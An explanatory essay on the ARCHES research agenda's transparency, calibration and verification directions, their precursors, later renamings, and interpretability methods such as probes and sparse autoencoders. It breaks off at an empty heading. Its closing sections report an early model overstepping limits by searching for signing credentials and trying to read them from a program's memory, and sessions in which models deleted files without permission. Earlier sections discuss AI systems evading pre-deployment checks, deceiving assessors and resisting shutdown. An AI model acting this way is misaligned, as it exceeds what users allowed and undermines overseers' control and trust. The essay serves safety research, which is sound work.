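# ARCHES on transparency, calibrated confidence and formal verification: what became of the three directions and who deserves credit

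## What ARCHES asked for in its first three directions

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, a report on how technical AI research might lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. ARCHES describes 29 research directions and considers how each could help and how it could do harm. The first three concern one person's ability to understand one AI system. Direction 1 is transparency and explainability, which covers methods for looking inside a system and for explaining its decisions. Direction 2 is calibrated confidence reports, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the system is right. Direction 3 is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification.

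AI systems are hard to understand because of how developers build them. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit the examples. No one writes down the rules the finished network follows or can simply read them off the numbers. Testing helps, but a system that passes its tests can still fail in cases nobody thought to test. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 experiment in which Su and colleagues trained an image classifier to 86% accuracy on small pictures, then found that they could force a wrong answer for 68% of the pictures by changing a single pixel. The network gave those wrong answers with an average confidence of 73%.

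Transparency, calibration and verification have all since become large research fields. One could read that growth as the success of ARCHES, or as proof that the fields would have grown anyway. To support either reading, one has to know what ARCHES asked for, which was much narrower than progress in three fields.

### The authors and their grid

Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, California. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"*. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), from September 2025, still lists CHAI as Critch's affiliation; it sorts the ways AI might kill nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended it. Krueger is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal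 and a member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, according to his Mila staff profile, *David Scott Krueger*. He also heads Evitable, a public-facing nonprofit on AI risk, as he states in *David Krueger* on Manifund, a charitable funding site.

ARCHES uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from causing human extinction. It focuses on extinction because people can agree on what that is more easily than on what counts as a global catastrophe. It leaves out futures in which people survive but live badly, and new weapons that AI might help someone invent.

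ARCHES treats the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which someone who wants a thing done hands the task to a machine. The more common word is "alignment", which roughly means getting an AI system to act according to someone's values. Critch and Krueger thought that term became unclear once several people with different wishes depended on the same system. Writing about delegation also let them avoid describing machines as having beliefs or desires.

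Their grid has two dimensions. One is the number of humans and AI systems involved, where "one human" can also be an institution united enough to act like a single person. The other is a set of three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when the first two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. In their running analogy a chief executive, Alice, has to know roughly how her employee Bob works, has to explain her wishes to him, and has to be able to revoke his building access if he starts behaving erratically. The 29 directions fall into the grid like this:

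| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI system | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| One human, several AI systems | 13–16 | 17–20 | no new direction |
| Several humans, one AI system | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Several humans, several AI systems | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

ARCHES places transparency, calibrated confidence and verification in the top left cell, labelled single/single comprehension. The same cell includes AI-assisted deliberation and models of how reasoners behave when their computing power is limited.

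ARCHES argues that solving the top row would not be enough, because any method that lets one person delegate to one powerful system can be expected to spread quickly to many people and many copies of the system. Critch in particular thinks extinction is most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes on its podcast interview with him.

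### Prepotent AI and two ways to miss it

The central concept of ARCHES is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse that transformation, even if they all agreed to try. Redirecting the change slightly does not count as stopping it.

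The definition deliberately leaves out general intelligence. Much earlier writing started from superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, but Critch and Krueger wanted the smallest set of abilities that would already be dangerous. A virus that gets past the immune system can kill a large animal without being cleverer than the animal. Similarly, an AI technology might become prepotent through one strong capacity, such as doing science and engineering without human help, copying itself faster than people can respond, or talking governments into giving up control of their resources.

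ARCHES also uses "misaligned" in a narrow sense. A prepotent system is misaligned if deploying it would create conditions that humans cannot survive. ARCHES expects this outcome by default because of what it calls the Human Fragility Argument. People need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, water and complex food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be fatal to people, and an unstoppable process that nobody has taken care to make safe would probably cause one. ARCHES concedes that no theory exists for determining how much care would be enough.

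ARCHES then sorts the ways a misaligned prepotent system could come into use by the situation of its developers. There may be no single team responsible for it. A team may fail to see that the system is or will become prepotent, or may recognize this but not see that it is misaligned. Or the team may understand the danger, and the system may get out against the team's will or the team may release it on purpose.

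The first three directions mainly concern failures of recognition. Unrecognized prepotence can arise before release, when developers never check for it or check badly, or afterwards, when a system in use gains abilities that its developers do not notice. Selection might favour systems whose dangerous abilities do not show, and a system capable of planning might learn to get around pre-deployment checks. Unrecognized misalignment occurs when a team knows it has built something prepotent and means to use it for good, but overestimates how safe it is. Failing to recognize prepotence makes this second mistake more likely, because a team that underestimates what its system can do will have designed its safety work for a weaker system.

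Critch later used a version of this pair for harms short of extinction. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to society as a whole into six types, including AI impacts that are "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected". One of its stories for the latter is about an email assistant that gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous, and so gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust each other.

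### Transparency

Each direction has a topic (the technique it names) and an intended use (the safety decision that the technique was supposed to inform). Critch made a similar distinction in a follow-up essay of November 2020, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*. He separated research areas, which already have groups of people working and publishing in them, from the directions he would like those areas to move in.

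Direction 1 is about interpretability, which covers both transparency (inspecting a system's inner workings) and explainability (showing what its decisions depend on, and so what would have changed them). ARCHES asks that developers, before releasing a system, understand enough of its workings "to determine that it is not misaligned and prepotent". This excludes only systems that are both, so a developer can meet the demand by showing either that the system could never become unstoppable, whatever its aims, or that it would leave people alive even if it were unstoppable. The first is easy to show for a weak system, but the demand becomes hard to meet as systems approach prepotence.

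Critch and Krueger give two reasons for inspecting a system's internal workings as well as its behavior. First, powerful systems will probably act too fast for people to supervise each decision, so much of the checking has to happen in advance. Second, inspection might catch a harmful pattern of reasoning before the system acts on it. They compare this to tax authorities requiring companies to keep records, which makes it harder to spend company money on crime.

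ARCHES says the goal of explanations is "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". The concern is that a developer might reward a system whenever people find its explanations convincing. When the system has decided correctly, a true account of its reasoning may earn the reward. When it has made a mistake, a true account would expose the mistake, and a plausible false one would earn more. The developer would then be training the system to deceive people when they most need the truth. In 2020, some methods for producing explanations in ordinary language already had a mild form of this defect, because they generated rationalizations after the fact that did not always match how the system had decided.

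People tend to prefer simple explanations, and in the same passage Critch and Krueger propose building such preferences into the training of explainable systems. This needs care, because a developer who optimized only for features that people instinctively like would again be rewarding persuasion. Critch and Krueger do distinguish those features from the ones that improve people's judgment.

ARCHES's main warning about Direction 1 is that successful research could backfire. Good interpretability tools would help engineers build more complex systems than they could otherwise manage. If the tools then failed on systems close to prepotence, even years of productive research would have brought those systems nearer without enabling anyone to check them.

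### Calibrated confidence

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate. Of all the statements to which it gives a probability between 89% and 91%, about 90% should be true. In symbols, for every confidence level p:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration differs from accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

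One of the two uses Critch and Krueger had in mind applies while a system is running. The system could shut down, act cautiously or call for human oversight when its confidence that a decision is in line with human interests falls too low. They point out that a confidence signal is already useful for deciding when to ask people for feedback if it does better than chance. But a system with mistaken starting assumptions may be confident precisely when it ought to defer.

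The other use comes before release and is much more demanding. ARCHES says that the decision to deploy a powerful system should come with a well-calibrated prediction that the system is aligned, or at least not prepotent. It imagines asking a confidence-reporting system how probable it is that the AI is aligned, but adds that someone must first define alignment and prepotence precisely enough for the question to have an answer.

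ARCHES gives an analogy in which Bob sells Alice an investment with a claimed 99% chance of doubling her money. She discounts his claim after finding that only 65% of the investments he sold with "over a 95% chance" of doubling did so. Charlie makes the same claim but has no record, so Alice asks how he arrived at his figure. She discounts his claim too when she learns that he did almost no research. This points to a further difficulty, because the release of a potentially prepotent system looks far more like Charlie's case than Bob's. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and no one will ever have a long series of such releases to check forecasts against, since one bad outcome could end the series. A system's good record on ordinary questions is some evidence, but those questions have answers that people can look up. The deployment decision would have to rest mostly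 on the reasons behind the forecast.

ARCHES also warns that calibrated safety reports may be fundamentally harder to produce for a system that can plan to deceive the people assessing it. As a remedy, it suggests transparency methods that would detect such planning. Direction 2 therefore depends on Direction 1 in the cases that matter most, which fits the paper's remark that calibrated confidence can be seen as a subproblem of transparency.

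### Formal verification

Direction 3 starts from a limit on testing. Critch and Krueger observe that no one would like to run an experiment to answer the question "Will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" They call it "unsatisfying and perhaps even reckless" to rely on trials alone for a system that might become prepotent.

ARCHES took other kinds of engineering as its model for formal verification. Before approving a bridge, engineers test its parts and also argue from physics. For example, if one force stays below 100 newtons and another below 200, the two together stay below 300. Writing out the argument shows its assumptions. The bridge can fail only if one of them is false, so reviewers know what to check. Safety engineers call a full structured argument of this kind, with its supporting evidence, a safety case, and a formal proof can be part of one. ARCHES called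 for formal methods to be used alongside experiments, and predicted growing demand for tools that could automatically assess how software would interact with the world.

The gap between topic and intended use is widest for formal verification. A proof shows that a system meets a specification, so someone has to write the specification first. Researchers can state exactly that small changes to an image must not change a classifier's answer, and then try to prove it, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "does not endanger humanity". Critch and Krueger acknowledge that writing down societal-scale criteria may need help from other directions, namely models of human thinking, inference of human beliefs, and a theory of how many systems coordinate, none of which is part of formal verification. The field could therefore advance a long way by its own standards without anyone writing the specification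 that ARCHES needed. A proof also depends on the software that checks it and the software that turns the program into machine instructions, so Critch and Krueger recommend keeping that trusted core small.

Critch and Krueger's warning about side effects is unusual because it concerns publishing too much. Machine-learning researchers keep back part of their data to test a finished system, because its performance on the training data overstates how well it works. Critch and Krueger apply the same reasoning to human developers. If developers have every safety specification while they work, they may fix whatever the automatic checks detect and overlook the rest. Passing the checks is then little evidence of real safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. They conclude that when the stakes are very high, developers should never see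 certain criteria during design, and those criteria should decide whether the system is released. This advice is in tension with the purpose of formal arguments, which was to let people inspect the assumptions, because fewer people can inspect a secret criterion. ARCHES calls the decision whether to publish a test "non-trivial" and doesn't discuss it further.

### Why the growth of a topic proves little

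Critch called ARCHES "very far from an authoritative or final statement" on the problem. He and Krueger apologized for incomplete coverage of existing work, and they cited such work under each of the three directions, so they were not presenting the topics as new. They did not rank the 29 directions. Transparency comes first because the list runs from the simplest arrangement of humans and machines to the most complex, and because they placed a direction that was useful in several places under the earliest one.

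Critch did give scores in his essay that November, but they were his own views and covered ten existing research areas. Interpretability got 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, tied with accountability for the highest score. Neither calibration nor formal verification was among the ten.

ARCHES also warned that major advances could fail to benefit existential safety if people deployed them without enough forethought. Methods that make one system safe for one user might encourage competing developers to release sooner. Methods that work on weak systems might create false confidence about strong ones. For example, "just turn it off" is sound advice for most machines but useless for one that runs a country's food distribution or acts to prevent its own shutdown.

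ARCHES says in section 1.3 that researchers would probably pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety. Companies want to debug their products, hospitals want to know when a diagnosis is doubtful, and aircraft makers want proofs about control software. Growth in the three topics therefore cannot show that anybody acted on ARCHES's advice, because ARCHES expected that growth either way. Given the side effects ARCHES describes, some of the growth might even reduce safety.

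Critch expected companies to take up interpretability to speed their own product development, and wrote that such uses "won't be my favorite applications". His own hopes for it were already shifting a little. In the essay he thought its most important application might be to keep institutions that rely heavily on AI from becoming opaque to one another, since opacity would make cooperation and regulation harder. Critch and Russell later wanted it for audits, so that a company could not escape blame just because nobody could understand its system. Both uses are about safety, but they differ from the one in ARCHES, where developers look inside their own system to decide whether to release it.

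A better test is whether the work affected decisions. For Direction 1, the evidence would be a developer releasing or withholding a powerful model because of what someone found in its workings. For Direction 2, it would be a stated probability that a system is aligned, with reasons to trust the figure and a rule for what happens when it is too low. For Direction 3, it would be a formal argument that played a substantial part in approving a system whose worst failure would be too harmful to risk observing. Even then, other people might have done the work without reading ARCHES, in which case ARCHES deserves little credit for it.

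## Earlier work on the same questions and the names used since

Many people were already doing such work when ARCHES came out in June 2020. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the academic database Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017 and 22 from 2018, followed by rapid growth. Work on "interpretable" AI or machine learning grew slowly until 2018, when they counted 33 works, and faster after that. The number of papers per year would probably have kept rising even if nobody had read ARCHES.

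### What each field had by June 2020

Transparency researchers mostly worked in one of two ways. Some made pictures of what happens inside a network. Jason Yosinski and colleagues released tools for this in 2015, and in 2017 Chris Olah and two co-authors described how to see what a chosen unit of the network responds to by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Other researchers explained single decisions without looking inside the model. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The largest weights in the formula mark the parts of the input that mattered most. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

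Critch and Krueger cite all three works under Direction 1. They do not cite the explainable AI program that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, started in 2017 and planned to run for four years. They also do not cite the Circuits articles, which Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. The Circuits researchers wanted to know how a network computes a response as well as what it responds to, so they studied the weights that connect its units. For example, they followed the connections from units that detect curves to later units that detect more complex shapes.

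The Circuits articles are probably missing because of timing. Critch and Krueger cite nothing later than 2018 under the first three directions, so their picture of each field was about two years old when they published ARCHES.

Calibration has a longer history, because meteorologists have scored probability forecasts for decades. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that it had become a problem for deep learning. Modern networks were more accurate than the small networks of the 1990s but often much more overconfident. Guo and colleagues also found a cheap repair, temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

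P(answer i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

When two possible answers score 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the leading answer is 98% if T is 1 and 88% if T is 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose T by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy on examples held out of training.

In the same year Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, in which a developer trains several networks from different random starting values and averages their predictions. Where the networks disagree, the average is less confident. Critch and Krueger cite both papers. Neither method makes up for the lack of past releases to check a safety forecast against. Temperature scaling, for example, needs held-out examples that resemble the cases the system will handle.

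Researchers had been working on formal verification of neural networks since at least 2006. The best-known advance before ARCHES was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two cases, so n units have up to 2^n combinations. Within any one combination the whole network is a linear function, so the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, can handle it. But 300 units give far too many combinations to try one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove or refute statements about networks of about 300 units in a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

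In 2018, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published an algorithm that trades exact answers for speed. It computes bounds on quantities such as how far the output can move when the input changes slightly, and a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound. Critch and Krueger cite this paper and Reluplex. The first international competition for neural-network verification tools took place in July 2020, too late for ARCHES to mention its results, but several groups had built the rival tools without any prompting from ARCHES.

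### Who had already called for this work

Critch and Krueger clearly weren't the first to present verification as safety research, though being first would still have counted for something. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), which *AI Magazine* first printed in 2015, listed verification among both its short-term and its long-term priorities. The article accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures.

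Russell and colleagues also described the specification problem that Direction 3 faces. A verification theorem, they explained, has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The system can be harmful even if the theorem is correct, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ leaves out something people care about. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. No proof can show that ψ was the right requirement, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

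Their long-term section recommended research on verification "with very general and capable AI systems in mind". It also pointed out that a machine that modifies itself could not simply verify its successor, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system of the same strength is reliable. Much of the intended use of Direction 3 had therefore been published five years before ARCHES. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the connection and present Direction 3 as one way to address the earlier article's "Verification" heading.

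Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) covered the engineering in more detail in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and all three are hard to write down for a system that learns. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what "recognizes pedestrians" means. Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while it moves.

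The October 2017 revision of Seshia and colleagues' paper brings together all three of ARCHES's topics. They wanted learning systems to explain their predictions, which would make the systems easier to model for a proof. They also wanted any measure of a component's uncertainty to carry through into the model of the whole system. Their examples came from driving, and the paper was not about extinction. The idea that explanation, stated uncertainty and proof belong together therefore predates ARCHES, though Critch and Krueger do not cite the paper.

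*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems, none of which is transparency, calibration or verification. The closest is distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. The list is a poor guide to its authors' later work, since Olah went on to study transparency.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Critch was one of the four authors. The area closest to Direction 2 is inductive ambiguity identification, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) treats in the most technical detail. The aim is for a system to detect when its training examples don't determine the right answer. One approach is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning,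 in which the learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times.

In April 2020, a few weeks before ARCHES, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. One of its recommendations asks AI developers and funders to support interpretability research "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing". It covers formal verification in an appendix. Krueger is among the dozens of listed authors, although, according to a note on the title page, those listed do not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

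Critch and Krueger had each already put their name to an agenda that covered some of this ground. They compare ARCHES with five earlier agendas and say that it gives more attention to systems with several users and to models of human thinking. Neither difference matters for the first three directions, which concern one person and one system. They also say that none of the five discusses existential risk directly. That is a little generous to ARCHES, since Russell and colleagues quote a passage about losing control of superintelligent systems and recommend research on it. But Critch and Krueger did make preventing extinction the explicit objective, and for each technique they worked out which pre-release mistake it might prevent and how its success might backfire.

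| Topic | Earliest of these agendas to name it | What ARCHES added |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Seshia and colleagues by 2017, as an aid to proof; Brundage and colleagues in 2020, for audits | Inspection before release, to rule out a system that is both misaligned and prepotent |
| Calibrated confidence | None under that name; Taylor and colleagues in 2016 come closest | A stated probability that the system is aligned or not prepotent |
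| Formal verification | Russell and colleagues in 2015 | A warning against showing developers every safety specification |

Of the three directions, ARCHES added most to calibration and least to verification. Many researchers were improving confidence estimates by 2020, but ARCHES called for a different kind of estimate, a forecast about the whole system's alignment that would inform its release.

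### How one field got two vocabularies

Researchers have since renamed parts of these fields, which makes later progress harder to trace, especially for transparency. The work closest to Direction 1 is now usually called "mechanistic interpretability", a term with at least four meanings according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). In the strictest sense, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. More loosely, it means any study of a network's internals. Some people use it for whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and others for all interpretability research.

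Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits work. In 2020, most machine-learning researchers saw image classification as the core of their field, and the usual way to interpret a classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect its answer. Evidence was growing that such maps could mislead. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from saliency maps, and the approach was new to computer vision.

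The researchers then moved to language models. Specialists in natural language processing had already been analyzing what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for interpretability. Their methods included probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal values. They had also argued at length about whether a successful probe shows that the network uses the information or only contains it.

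The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many joined because they feared that AI might end humanity and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, which the older community rarely read. Some argued against publishing at all because they thought interpretability research could speed up the development of dangerous systems. When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, language researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

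Some of those complaints are easy to check. Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal values with values from another run to see whether the output changes. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older community, so their history is partly one side's account of the dispute, but that doesn't affect the dates.

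In ARCHES's terms, the older community was already working on much of the topic, and the newcomers' work was closer to the intended use. A history that includes only papers explicitly concerned with extinction will start too late and credit the wrong people with the methods. People's reasons for doing the work also changed greatly after 2020, which a reader who looks only at methods may miss.

Searching by name has similar problems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The 23 exclude relevant papers that use other terms and work published only on blogs. The search term also brings in unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers all write about mechanistic explanations. Some results date from as early as 2010, ten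 years before Olah used the term for neural networks.

### Testing whether a later name fits

A more reliable test is to compare the later work with the ARCHES direction by object, output and use, whatever name the work goes by. The object of the first three directions is a single AI system. The output is an account of the system's workings for Direction 1, a calibrated probability for Direction 2, and a proof or formal argument for Direction 3. The main use is to decide whether to release the system. Later work is on a direction's topic if its object and output match, and it is the work Critch and Krueger asked for if its use matches too.

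| Later name | Direction | Same object? | Same output? | Same use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 1 | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Alignment auditing | 1 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Uncertainty quantification | 2 | Usually | Partly | Rarely |
| Abstention | 2 | Yes | No | Only while the system runs |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 3 | Yes, with its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | 3 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
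| Verifiable claims | 3 | Often not | No | Partly |

Mechanistic interpretability, in either of its technical senses, meets the test's criteria for object and output. The use of the research varies from paper to paper, since a researcher may trace a circuit out of curiosity, to fix a product or to look for dangerous plans. When the term only identifies the author's community, the test can't be applied because the term doesn't describe what the author did.

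Alignment auditing means investigating whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend. Its purpose is close to that of Direction 1, but auditors also interview the model and test its behavior. Finding a hidden aim purely by asking questions helps safety but is not evidence of progress in transparency.

Uncertainty quantification is an older and broader term from statistics and engineering. It covers error bars, ranges and measures of disagreement between models, many of which do not give the probability that an answer is right. When they do, the answer is usually about something like a medical image or a material's strength, and the probability has no bearing on whether to release the system that produced it.

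Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is too low. It serves the more modest of Critch and Krueger's two purposes for calibration, which is to make a running system stop or ask for help. But a system can abstain well without calibrated numbers. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% on answers that are right 40% of the time. A rule that blocks every answer below 95% would still remove the worst ones. The perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every day a 30% chance of rain, however, has no basis for staying silent on any particular day. So a paper on abstention may report a real success without any improvement in calibration. KWIK learning belongs mostly with abstention, and so does MIRI's work on ambiguity.

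Guaranteed safe AI is the closest match to Direction 3 and agrees with it on almost every point. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define it by three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They want this approach for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and they argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems.

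It also closely resembles the scheme that Seshia and colleagues set out before ARCHES, with new names for the environment model and the property to check. Seshia co-wrote the 2024 paper, as did Russell, Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. Passing the test shows that two pieces of work address the same question, but not that the later one came from ARCHES. In this case, the authors had their own earlier work to build on.

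The term "safety case" is harder to judge. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, so the term is much older than ARCHES. Critch and Krueger describe something very like a safety case when they discuss bridges and rockets. But a safety case can rest entirely on tests and expert judgment, while Direction 3 aimed to strengthen the formal part. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term broadly, for arguments that may be empirical, theoretical or both. A developer who publishes a safety case has therefore adopted the intended use of Direction 3, but readers have to check the document to see whether formal verification contributed anything.

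"Verifiable claims", the central term of Brundage and colleagues, fails the test. It shares a word with formal verification, their report appeared within weeks of ARCHES, and Krueger is an author of both, but they use the term for statements that someone can produce evidence for or against. Many of these statements concern companies, such as whether a competitor will follow good practice or cut corners. They expect the evidence to make a claim more or less likely, and they warn in a footnote that formval verification is something else. An outside audit of a company's safety practices could strengthen a verifiable claim without advancing Direction 3.

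### Reading later results into earlier phrases

Looking past differences in names helps give earlier work its due, but it can also give that work too much credit, because a vague sentence can look like a prediction once the result is known. Critch and Krueger hoped that people could use records of a system's reasoning "to detect undesirable cognitive patterns" before they led to harm. The phrase doesn't specify what such a pattern would look like, where in the network to search or how to tell a real signal from a coincidence, so almost any success in interpretability would fit it. If researchers later find an internal signal that appears when a model is about to lie, that fit alone would not show that ARCHES predicted it.

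Such a generous reading can take credit away from ARCHES as well as give it. In 2016 Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, who had built a system that describes its image classifications in words, wrote that future models might "begin to explain the internal mechanism of deep models", a remark Critch and Krueger quote. If expressing that hope were enough to earn credit, Hendricks and colleagues would have anticipated mechanistic interpretability four years before Olah named it, and ARCHES would have added nothing to what they wrote.

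Shared comparisons are weak evidence of borrowing for the same reason. Like Critch and Krueger, Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as an example. They report that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. Bridges are a stock example in safety engineering, so two groups making the same argument could easily have chosen them independently.

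It is useful to ask what a reader in June 2020 could have done with a given passage in ARCHES. Some passages could have been tested immediately, such as the warning about rewarding explanations for being convincing. A reader could have rewarded one model for explanations that people approve of and another for explanations that match its actual reasoning, then compared how each explains its errors. The result could have gone against Critch and Krueger if the first model's explanations of its mistakes had been just as honest as the second's.

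## What transparency research has achieved

That comparison requires an independent way to find out how a model actually reached its answer. In 2020, researchers had only begun to develop such methods for language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers have since built several partial methods, and at least one large AI company now uses them on new models before release.

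### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. Most interpretability methods are attempts to work out what these unlabeled numbers represent.

The simplest method is still the probe, the small classifier that language researchers were already using by 2020. It might learn, for example, to tell activations from true statements apart from activations from false ones. A linear probe has the form

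P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models, gives an example of a common shortcut that skips the training. Researchers took two nearly identical prompts, one about an AI undergoing a simulated test and one about an AI having a conversation, and subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's. The difference is a direction, and the further a new activation points that way, the more likely it is that the network represents its situation as a test.

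Probes find only what somebody has thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get around this. A network represents many more concepts than it has units, so a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a much larger dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

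The list f holds the strength of every feature, and nearly all of its entries should be zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The left-hand term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the other penalizes the use of many features. The number λ sets the trade-off. Suppose ten features of strength 1 would rebuild an activation perfectly, while three of them would leave a squared error of 2. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 5 with ten features and 3.5 with three, so training favors using three. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 1 and 2.3, so training favors using all ten. A concept that is rare, or that contributes little to the activation, may therefore never get its own feature.

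People or other models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

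### Finding a feature and testing it

A label is only a guess about what a feature does. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a good example of how to test a label. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

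The researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. One feature, which they had labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active at times during the episode and peaked when the model proposed low-level tools for reading the program's memory. This is only a correlation, since the feature might have responded to the names of the tools without affecting what the model did.

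To find out, they changed the activations while the model continued from the same point:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change, with negative values weakening the feature. At each strength they sampled many continuations and counted how often the model kept searching for credentials and how often it refused. Both weakening and moderately strengthening the feature reduced the searching. With the feature weakened, the model never considered reading the program's memory and continued the task by ordinary means, whereas with moderate strengthening it stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. If the feature simply promoted unsafe behavior, strengthening it should have increased the searching.

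So the feature does affect behavior, but its label is a poor guide to how. Anthropic explains this by proposing that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small increase makes the idea more available and a large one triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did increase the bad behavior, and stronger increases then led to refusals. The other evidence for this explanation is rather thin. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all unpleasant, but the highest similarities were only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical.

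Another of the April experiments had an even less intuitive result. The researchers took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and sampled new continuations. Strengthening directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while strengthening frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model then deliberated more before acting.

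### Tracing a computation

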